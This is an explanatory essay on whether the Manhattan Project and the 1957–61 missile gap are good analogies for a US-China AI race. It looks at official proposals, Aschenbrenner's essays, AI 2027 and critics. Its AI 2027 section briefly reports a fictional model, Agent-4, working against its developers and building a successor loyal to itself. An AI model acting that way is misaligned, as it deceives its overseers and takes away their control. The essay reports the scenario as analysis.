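# The Manhattan Project and the Missile Gap as Analogies for an AI Race

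## The two episodes and how an argument from analogy works

The Manhattan Project was the American-led wartime program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. The missile gap was a supposed Soviet advantage in long-range missiles. Many American politicians, journalists and voters believed in it between 1957 and 1961, but it turned out not to exist. Both episodes come up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), especially over whether the United States is in a race with China to build it. A race here means a contest in which each side speeds up because it believes the other may get there first. People who want a large and urgent government effort tend to cite the Manhattan Project, while people who suspect Washington of exaggerating China's strength tend to cite the missile gap.

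### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they named fission. Fission releases energy and neutrons, which can split more nuclei. By the spring of 1939 physicists in several countries could see that a chain reaction, and perhaps a bomb, might be possible. Germany had some of the best of these physicists when it went to war that September.

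American work stayed fairly small until 1942, when the US Army took it over, put General Leslie Groves in charge and turned it into a crash program. A crash program is a state-backed effort that accepts high cost and waste to get a technology as early as possible. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, workers separated the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. At Hanford, in Washington State, they made plutonium, an artificial element that serves the same purpose. At Los Alamos, New Mexico, a laboratory under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the bombs. The project cost $2 billion (about $30 billion in 2019 dollars, according to Martin and Halina in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*) and produced two working types of bomb in three years.

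Germany surrendered in May 1945, before any bomb was ready. The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. The Army ran the project until the end of 1946, then handed it to a civilian commission.

The United States now had a monopoly, meaning that only one side had the technology. The monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A lead is the time the follower needs to reach what the leader has now, so the American lead in the summer of 1945 was just over four years.

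### The missile gap

On 21 August 1957 a Soviet R-7 rocket flew some 6,000 kilometres to the Kamchatka peninsula. It was the first long flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October a rocket of the same family put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. No American ICBM had yet flown successfully. An ICBM could reach its target in about half an hour and nothing could stop it, whereas a bomber took hours and air defences could shoot at it on the way. A large Soviet ICBM force might therefore, in principle, destroy American bombers before they left the ground.

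A gap, in this context, is a claimed difference in capability between two rivals, and the missile gap was a claim that the Soviet Union was ahead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it by boasting that missiles were coming off the production line like sausages. Senator John F. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958 and campaigned on it for president in 1960. The worry also came from US intelligence. That same August, a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the agreed written judgment of the US intelligence agencies with dissents recorded in footnotes, estimated that the Soviet Union could field perhaps 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962.

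President Dwight Eisenhower had reason to doubt this. Secret flights over Soviet territory by the U-2 spy plane had turned up no large force, but Eisenhower would not expose the flights to win the argument.

Satellite photographs settled the matter. Corona, an American satellite that dropped its film to earth by parachute, returned its first pictures in August 1960. In February 1961 Kennedy's own defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, or that if there was one, the United States was ahead. An NIE of September 1961 put the Soviet force at no more than 25 ICBMs, and the true number seems to have been four. The Americans were right that the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first, but they had overestimated how many it went on to build.

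### Source, target and the process between them

An argument from analogy takes something that holds in one case and concludes that it holds in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual form, which in plain words runs:

- The source case resembles the target case in certain known respects.
- The source case has some further feature.
- So the target case plausibly has that feature too, or one like it.

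The conclusion of an argument from analogy is never certain, and counting resemblances is a poor way to judge how well supported it is. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might well support life because, like the earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons. These resemblances are real but give his conclusion little support, because Reid had no account of how moons and orbits help to produce life. An extra resemblance can even weaken an argument. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which gives some reason to think that Mars may once have had simple life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but it is less likely to have life because cold works against life.

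An argument from analogy depends on how the resemblances are connected to the further feature being inferred. The philosopher Mary Hesse required this connection to be causal in her 1966 account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. In Paul Bartha's 2010 account, the advocate of the analogy must first explain how the outcome came about in the source case. The critic then looks for a "critical disanalogy", something that this process depended on and that the target case lacks.

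Hesse's requirement may be too strict for science in general. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin guessed, correctly, that pointed metal would attract lightning as it attracted the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He based this on twelve properties that the two shared, with no known causal link. But Franklin had a long list of shared properties and could propose an experiment to check the thirteenth. The Manhattan Project and the missile gap each happened once, and nobody can rerun either. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, so an argument from them depends entirely on its causal explanation.

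In the target case, the AI race, the rivals are usually the United States and China. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which far exceeds them at it. Companies compete by building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. This requires compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever has a copy of them can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A competitor without access to a model's weights may still try to copy its abilities through distillation, which is training another model on its outputs.

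The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. AI's lack of resemblance to uranium or rockets therefore doesn't by itself refute either analogy. For most of the arguments at issue here, the fact that a bomb explodes and a model does not is a surface difference. But a thief can copy a model's weights and run them, whereas a spy with a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium. This difference affects how a rival catches up, so it bears on any argument about how long a lead will last.

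In 2019, Martin and Halina argued that the Manhattan Project repaid the money spent on it because it started from about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence. If the success of 1945 depended on settled science, and AI research has no equivalent, then the argument from analogy for a crash program fails, however many other similarities there are. Both conditions are open to dispute, and a judgment about AI research in 2019 cannot settle whether the second holds in 2026.

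Other differences on their list are harder to classify. A single state paid for the Manhattan Project, while profit-seeking companies do most of the work on AI. This difference matters if the project needed a state's power to conscript experts and enforce silence, but not if it simply needed a great deal of money. Much of the disagreement over both analogies is similarly about whether some feature of 1942 or 1957 helped cause what happened or was incidental to it.

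A critical disanalogy defeats the argument, but the conclusion may still be true. A crash program for AI might succeed for reasons unrelated to Los Alamos, and American estimates of China might be too high even if nobody is repeating the mistakes of 1958. An advocate also needs far less support to claim that a crash program deserves serious study than to claim that it would deliver superintelligence ahead of China.

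### How leaders use history

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded that leaders use historical analogies to work out what kind of situation they face and what to do about it, as well as to justify policies they have already chosen. He drew on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study the American decisions of 1965 on Vietnam. Three comparisons mattered most, and an official who accepted one of them was already some way toward choosing a response. Officials who thought of Munich, where Britain and France had given way to Hitler in 1938, saw an aggressor to stop early. In Korea, American troops had held off an invasion from a communist north. Officials who expected the Americans to lose readily thought of Dien Bien Phu, the site of the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

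Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, saw a shift toward using analogies for justification after the attacks of September 2001. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, and opponents compared the war to Vietnam. In Mumford's view, both sides did so for ideological effect. Khong and Mumford can both be right. One official may call for a Manhattan Project for AI because the comparison has shaped their view of China, and another because the name suggests success and a large budget.

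The Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help officials use historical analogies better. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) describes their main procedure. Officials first list what they know about the present situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone cites a precedent, they list its similarities to and differences from the present case, and May advised further discussion unless they could name at least three of each. Another technique, which Neustadt and May called Alexander's question, is to ask what new evidence would change a presumption. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, the book applies the first steps to the Truman administration's handling of the Korean War.

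Applying this to Washington in late 1957 shows its value. It was known that the Soviet Union had flown an ICBM, unclear how many it was building, and presumed that it would build about as many as it could. Public argument over the next three years mostly failed to distinguish the three. Alexander's question also had a good answer: photographs of the places where the missiles were expected to be.

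Neustadt and May's example of success is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, two years after Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. Donato recounts that Kennedy and a small group of advisers examined their analogies before relying on them. The likeness between a surprise air strike on Cuba and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against the strike, while the group dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade as unhelpful. May's rule of three is better as a prompt for thought than as a test of an analogy, because all three likenesses can be irrelevant, like Reid's moons, and a single difference can be enough to defeat the analogy.

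### Nuclear lessons in research on AI

Scholars have drawn on nuclear history in writing about AI for about a decade. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025) searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. Hatz selected 43 works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. The selection excludes works that discussed the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory, that made no recommendations, or that only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI such as weapons.

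They fall into four problem areas:

- The early development and governance of a transformative technology, including the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test.
- International security and strategy, where writers borrow ideas such as deterrence. Most of them agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.
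- International institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities.
- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from the licensing and liability rules for nuclear power.

None of the four is about how one state estimates another's strength, which is the whole subject of the missile gap.

Critics of these proposals usually object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. Hatz replies that the analogy has several uses that don't require close similarity. It supplies concepts, as when one group reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. It widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international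 body. It also provides warnings about what will not work.

The reply is persuasive for concepts and for imagination, since a borrowed idea can be judged on its own merits afterwards. It is weaker for warnings. One lesson in the review comes from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Concluding from this that China would reject a similar plan for AI assumes that the same causal process is present in both cases. The selection rules may also make the analogy look slightly better than it is, because someone who saw no lessons in nuclear history would be unlikely to write a paper that qualified.

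The speeches and policy proposals about a race with China mostly go beyond borrowing concepts. They predict that something will happen, or will go wrong, because it did before. Put as their advocates might put them, the predictions rest on six processes:

- The crash program: money, urgency and a tolerance for waste produced the bomb years before ordinary research would have.
- Secrecy: the project kept what it learned from its enemies for long enough to matter.
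- Fear of a rival program: the belief that Germany might get a bomb started the work and kept it urgent.
- The value of being first: the monopoly of 1945 to 1949 gave the United States an advantage worth the price.
- The estimate of a rival: with little evidence to go on, analysts and politicians credited the Soviet Union with far more missiles than it had.
- Action on that estimate: the United States built weapons in answer to a Soviet force that was not there.

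## How speeches, essays and scenarios about AI use the two analogies

In November 2024, a bipartisan commission that advises the US Congress on relations with China asked Congress to set up a Manhattan Project for AGI. The energy secretary made the same comparison three months later. Outside government, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), two of the best-known forecasts of a race to superintelligence, both describe Washington taking more control of the leading American AI companies and tightening security around their work. The missile gap comes up less often, though by October 2026 people were using it in the debate over whether to slow American AI development.

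### Official calls for a Manhattan Project

The commission's proposal comes first among the ten key recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved. They asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and they named two powers that it would need:

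- **Multiyear contracts.** The executive branch would get broad authority to sign contracts lasting several years, with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually funds agencies a year at a time, which makes it hard for an agency to promise that it will still be a customer when a data centre opens.
- **A DX rating.** The defense secretary would give this rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". It is the higher of two levels in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules under which the government can push its orders to the front of the queue. A supplier must fill a DX-rated order before any other.

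The DX rating is the part of the proposal that most resembles the Manhattan Project. In September 1942 General Groves obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority rating, which let the project claim scarce materials ahead of other military programs. Otherwise, the commissioners borrowed the project's scale and urgency but specified almost nothing about how to organize the effort. They did not call for a government laboratory, a military commander or wartime secrecy, and the money would go to existing companies. Tong noted in a Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategies.

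The commission also left the goal unclear. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then adds that such systems would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system could meet the first description and fall well short of the second, which is closer to superintelligence. Groves's staff could judge their success by whether the bomb exploded, but people running a program built to the commission's wording could argue for years about whether they had reached the goal.

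Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the proposal with Axios (2025) in February 2025. Axios described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither Congress nor the new Trump administration planned much AI regulation.

That same month Chris Wright, three weeks into his job as energy secretary, toured the laboratories his department had inherited from the wartime project. On 24 February he spoke to reporters outside Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos. According to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, Wright credited the original project with ending the Second World War, saving tens of thousands of American lives and setting the United States up to win the Cold War. He then called AI "the next Manhattan Project" and said it would be "equally harrowing" to come second. Four days later, at Oak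 Ridge, he spoke of a "Manhattan Project 2", according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. The public radio station WPLN quoted him as saying there that it was critical for the United States to win this race "just like Manhattan Project 1".

Wright's main lesson from history was the danger of coming second. In 1942 the danger was that Hitler might have an atomic bomb and the Allies might not. Wright gave no comparable account of what would happen if China got ahead in AI, beyond stressing how much AI will matter in defence, economics and science. He may well be right about that, but coming second in an important technology need not be a disaster, and with electricity it was not one for anybody.

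The policies Wright attached to the name were also far from a crash program. The Oak Ridge visit coincided with a one-day event at which more than 1,000 scientists from nine national laboratories tried out commercial AI models. In the Department of Energy's official statement, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright said the country was at the start of a new Manhattan Project but "must unleash our energy dominance" first. WPLN reported that the department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. According to a Department of Energy account of a clean-up workshop, a department official used "Manhattan Project 2.0 vision" for work at former weapons sites in Tennessee and Ohio. The podcast site Angry Planet, in *Which Way to Armageddon?*, quoted a departmental post on X: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED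 STATES WILL WIN". In uses like these, the name is a brand rather than a serious argument.

By 2026 the White House had a website, SI.gov, devoted to the race. Its front page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, announces a race for "Super Intelligence" and adds, "We intend to win it." The page doesn't mention the Manhattan Project, but it prominently features the Genesis Mission, a program that joins 15 federal agencies with industry and the national laboratories to use AI in science. The site uses "Super Intelligence" more loosely than most writing on the subject does. The term evidently covers what most people just call AI, since the site offers schoolchildren "SI literacy".

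The prize differs too. According to the site, whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security rewards. One of the executive orders it features promotes the export of American chips, models and standards to allies. A contest for customers and technical standards calls for selling the technology as widely as possible, whereas the Manhattan Project tried to keep its technology from spreading. So an official who talks of winning the race may mean either contest, and a listener who assumes the atomic one will expect policies that the administration is not pursuing.

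### Other lessons from the same project

Some writers want a national effort, but not one modeled on the Manhattan Project. Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, replied to the commission in April 2025 with *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. They proposed the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon, as the model. By their account, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) a year, or about $100 billion in today's economy. But the Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single use, whereas Apollo was public and civilian.

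Their main objection is that AGI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon". A country would then benefit by using it across the economy, which secrecy would hinder. They also expect secrecy to reduce public trust, and they point to nuclear power, which they say caused only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years but still lost public support because people associated it with bombs and radiation. They doubt that the United States would necessarily win such a race, because China is good at building data centres and power stations and has been adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

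Apollo is an odd choice for anyone hoping to avoid a race, though. President Kennedy started it to beat the Soviet Union to a single spectacular goal, and the spin-offs that Chessen and Martell admire were mostly incidental. Their case for wide adoption of AI would be just as strong without the comparison to Apollo.

*China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, a 2025 article in The National Interest, argues that the Manhattan Project succeeded because of talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country now applying that formula. The commission, by contrast, had emphasized priority and urgency. All of these sources accept that the project worked, but they disagree about why.

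### The government project in *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that refer to atomic history throughout. In the introduction, he suggests that the few hundred people who see what is coming in AI may be remembered like Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller, three of the physicists behind American nuclear weapons.

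The forecast starts with AGI, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible by 2027. Large numbers of AGI systems would then automate AI research and squeeze perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. Superintelligence would follow quickly. He compares this jump to the one from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did about as much damage as a very large raid with ordinary bombs. The hydrogen bomb came less than ten years later and was around a thousand times more powerful.

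The comparison has some merit because the second step depends on the first in both cases. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and in the forecast AGI does the research that produces superintelligence. The comparison can help a reader see why the second step might matter more than the first, but it isn't evidence that the second step will be fast. That depends on how much automated researchers can achieve with limited compute, which has nothing to do with the physics of fusion.

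Aschenbrenner also expected total investment in AI to reach around $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 percent of American GDP. He cites the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents for national spending on a single technology, but each peaked at only about 0.4 percent of GDP. His examples of investment on a comparable scale are other episodes, such as the British railway boom of the 1840s.

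Aschenbrenner also uses the history of the atomic bomb to argue for secrecy at an early stage, when it looks excessive to the scientists involved. In 1940 Leo Szilard pressed a reluctant Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had a misleading measurement of their own and went on to rely on heavy water, which was much harder to get. Aschenbrenner concludes that AI companies should protect their research secrets now, before most people can see why they matter. He thought the companies were carelessly handing those secrets to China.

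Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over AI development in 2027 or 2028, and he calls the result "The Project". He does not expect outright nationalization and suggests that the leading companies might work with the government much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin works with the Pentagon, perhaps through a joint venture. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. His model for relations with allies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other. Other countries would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they agreed not to build their own, an offer like Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

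Aschenbrenner both predicts and recommends all this. He thinks it would be reckless to leave superintelligence to a start-up, which has no proper chain of command and could not keep out Chinese spies. He also thinks the United States has to stay ahead of China, because even a short lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive.

But he doesn't want the United States to go as fast as possible whatever the danger. He values a large lead partly because it would let the leader slow down. With a lead of two years rather than two months, a country could stop for six months to make its systems safe and still be ahead. The argument is serious, but it depends on two things that the atomic parallels don't establish. The people in charge would have to be willing to give up part of their lead when the time came. The project would also have to increase the lead, and a conspicuous American effort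 might instead provoke a Chinese one. Chessen and Martell raise this second problem when they warn that copying the Manhattan Project could spark a militarized race.

Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund named after the essay. The date he gave for the government takeover has not yet arrived, and as of late 2026 private companies still run the leading American AI projects.

### The race in *AI 2027*

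Daniel Kokotajlo, who like Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese one, DeepCent, month by month. *AI 2027* draws few explicit parallels with Los Alamos, but its plot contains most of the same parts: a rival, spies, a secret program and a reason to continue it.

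- **Mid-2026.** China is short of advanced chips. Its leaders pool the country's AI research around DeepCent, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights.
- **February 2027.** Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage.
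- **August 2027.** OpenBrain's AI systems are now greatly speeding up AI research. The few officials who know about it are as grim as their predecessors at the worst moments of the Cold War. They draw up plans to hand OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies, and even to bomb China's.
- **September and October 2027.** OpenBrain's researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks this to the press. Government officials join the company's executives on an oversight committee, which has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. DeepCent is about two months behind.

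The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee decides it has to keep going. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, the US government comes to rely on the new system to compete with China, and by 2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds safer models whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

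In AI 2027, the rivalry gives the Americans a reason for each step. The theft justifies secrecy and a government presence inside the company, and the shrunken lead justifies concentrating compute in one place. By October, the two-month lead is the reason not to stop, despite evidence that the system is dangerous. In the happier ending, the president also centralizes compute, giving OpenBrain its American competitors' share so that it can slow down and still stay ahead. This is Aschenbrenner's idea of spending a lead, but in the scenario whether it happens depends on a committee vote.

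Committee members who believed that DeepCent was two months behind would feel the same pressure even if it were really two years behind. Their estimate is about right in the story, so AI 2027 doesn't explore the error made in the missile gap, which was to overestimate a rival. But such an error would do the most harm in October 2027 of the plot.

*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation. It doesn't endorse the slowdown ending as a plan either, since that ending relies on some luck and leaves so much power with so few people. Aschenbrenner's essays and *AI 2027* agree surprisingly closely about what would happen but disagree about whether it is desirable. Aschenbrenner expects a government project to provide room for caution, while *AI 2027* suggests that it would hide the warning signs from nearly everyone who might object, and that the people who did see them would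 be focused on China.

A story like this shows that the steps fit together and that no one has to be stupid or wicked for them to happen, but not that they are likely. Each added detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable as a whole, and someone with other assumptions could write an equally coherent one in which the theft fails.

The authors later explained that 2027 was their single most likely year at publication, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 they released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding some years later than the scenario does. The plot would still make sense with a delay, but the contest could change, because China would have more time to make its own advanced chips and American officials would have more time to consider the decision they face in the scenario's October.

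### The missile gap as a warning

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Project Maven and then its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned against making a "bomber-missile gap" error over AI. The phrase refers to both the missile gap and a similar scare in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to build far more long-range bombers than it did.

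He explains his reasoning at more length in the *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum on AI and national security. He writes that leaders in the United States and China are each convinced that the other side is rapidly developing military systems that use AI. Exaggerated claims about the technology, together with real uncertainty about what other armed forces have, feed "a dangerous cycle of mutual suspicion and misinterpretation". As a result, both countries could rush out systems that are untested and perhaps unsafe.

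Shanahan also dismissed the idea that the United States had already "lost" the AI race. From his own experience, he thought the Chinese military was having as much trouble as the Pentagon in putting AI into wide use. He proposed talks between the two countries that would include defence officials with hands-on knowledge of AI. He also wanted the intelligence agencies to continuously update comparisons of the United States with China and Russia, covering money, technology and how each military is reorganizing to use AI. Such comparisons make sense if the worry is a repeat of 1958, when the agencies were estimating numbers of Soviet missiles they could not see.

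But Shanahan did not conclude that the United States should ease off. In the same testimony he called for bigger bets on AI, more money and more tolerance of risk, and said that the country "cannot afford to slow down". A military can think its rival is overrated and still want better equipment. As Shanahan uses it, the missile-gap analogy supports getting better information and talking to the other side, but leaves open how fast American work should go. He was still challenging the "AI arms race" narrative in July 2025, according to the description of *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast episode that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) posted.

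In October 2026, Ben Vagle's *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, published in the online law and security forum Just Security, used the analogy to reject the argument that "pacing" American AI development would let China win. Vagle held that people who make this argument misjudge Beijing's capabilities.

By that autumn, AI agents had been involved in several alarming incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for frontier AI development to slow down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. A government could do this by capping the compute that companies use for research, for example. Parrack thinks the United States can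 pace without losing its lead over China, because its main advantage is having several times as much compute, and its research lead of a few months is secondary.

The debate resembles the committee's dilemma in *AI 2027*, where there is evidence of danger and a proposal to slow down, but also an objection that China is right behind. Vagle uses the missile gap to challenge that objection directly.

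Vagle makes a stronger claim than Shanahan. Shanahan says that both sides may be misjudging each other's military AI, and his argument depends only on the premise that governments with poor information tend to assume the worst. Vagle says that many Americans are wrong about China, and showing this requires evidence about China. The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 can make readers more willing to consider that claim, but it can't establish it, just as the false alarm over Soviet missiles didn't show that the Soviet Union was weak in tanks.

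The missile gap claim in 1960 was that the Soviet Union was ahead, or about to be. Hardly anyone in the pacing debate says that China leads now; the claim is that it would take the lead if the United States slowed down. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the missile gap was also largely a forecast, and it rested on a presumption about how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. A prediction that China would overtake a slower America also has to assume something about what China can and will choose to build, and the comparison could be useful for examining that assumption.

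### Whether race language changes opinion

Critics of these analogies often assume that hearing about a race makes people keener to compete. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could do harm even if there were no race, by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and making cooperation between countries harder.

For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Some read a nationalist message that the United States needed to stay ahead in AI, others read about the dangers of an arms race with China, others read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall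 behind China, even if this made an arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid such a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

On average people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to one barely predicted their answers to the other. Most of the messages made little difference, but the warning about the dangers of an arms race lowered agreement with more military investment by about a quarter. The nationalist message, the closest of the three to what Wright said at Los Alamos, did not noticeably raise support for military investment.

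This gives some reason to doubt that race talk easily stirs up the public. Most Americans may already have been familiar with the idea of competing with China, so that one more paragraph about it added nothing, while the risks were new to them. The experiment is a limited guide to the present because it took place more than four years before ChatGPT, tested a short text read once, and used no messages built around the Manhattan Project or the missile gap. The respondents also had no decisions to make, unlike the officials Khong studied from 1965. He found that the officials' analogies affected which options they took seriously. A comparison could therefore strongly influence a few dozen people in Washington and San Francisco even if it has little effect on the average voter.

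### Gibbons on how the framing steers policy

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks the comparison has had this kind of influence. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that nuclear weapons seem to have become the dominant analogy for AI, and includes the commission's recommendation and Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" among her examples. She argues in the subtitle that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy "off course". She wants the US government to have space and time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI, and a race leaves little of either.

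The official record only partly supports this. The commission did ask for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, and appeals to urgency discourage taking time. But Wright applied the name to energy policy and to a day of trying out commercial models, and the White House wants to export American AI, which no one running a second Manhattan Project would do. The analogy seems to have affected the tone of policy more than its content. That could still matter a good deal, because a government convinced that coming second would be catastrophic will find reasons to put off anything that slows it down, including safety rules unrelated to secrecy or bombs.

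The economic historian Adam Tooze has a different complaint. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and come back with a story whose ending is reassuring, often without saying so. The nuclear arms race, for instance, is a story in which statesmen managed the danger and the West won. This describes Wright's version very well but fits others badly. *AI 2027* uses the same elements and finishes one of its endings with human extinction, and an opinion piece on the left-wing site Common Dreams invokes the Manhattan Project to argue that a second one "may well push us over the edge".

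Gibbons does not reject nuclear comparisons altogether. She compares an American president, who can order the launch of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, with people such as Altman and Amodei, who decide whether to release AI models that could eventually contribute to harm on a very large scale. The mechanism differs, because the harm from AI would come later, when other people misused the models. But she finds the analogy helpful for drawing attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to single individuals. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with the present arrangement.

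This use of nuclear history might be awkward for advocates of a national AGI program. Several company heads now make these decisions separately, and each can at least see what the others are doing. Merging the companies' work into one secret project could leave a single person to make them.

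## How a crash program produced the bomb, and whether AI can be built that way

By 1942 physicists knew in outline how an atomic bomb would work. If enough uranium-235 or plutonium came together quickly enough, a chain reaction would cause an explosion. But nobody had enough of either material. Only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Isotope Separation Methods* (2014). It is chemically almost identical to the common form, uranium-238, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate the two. Plutonium existed only in specks. The Hiroshima bomb would contain about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the Manhattan Project spent most of its money on producing these materials.

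### Several routes at once

In the spring of 1942 there were five plausible ways to make bomb material. Engineers could separate uranium-235 in three ways, by spinning uranium gas in a centrifuge, by pumping the gas through very fine barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly faster (gaseous diffusion), or by bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with magnets so that the lighter ones land in a different place (the electromagnetic process). They could also make plutonium in a reactor in two ways, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

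James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the work for the government, thought all five methods had about the same chance of success. If the project dropped two or three of them, it might unknowingly drop the quickest. Conant and his colleagues recommended going ahead with all five, although this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and some of the work would probably be useless. A peacetime manager would more likely have tested the methods on a small scale, picked the best and then built one plant, which would have been cheaper but much slower.

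The project dropped the centrifuge late in 1942. General Groves wrote in his memoir that the separation methods "were whittled down to two" for practical reasons, in a passage that Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects* (2025) reproduces. Groves still kept substantial backups. The historian Wellerstein notes in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that the project built heavy water plants at four sites in case graphite proved unsuitable for the Hanford reactors. Graphite worked, and the project never used the heavy water on a large scale.

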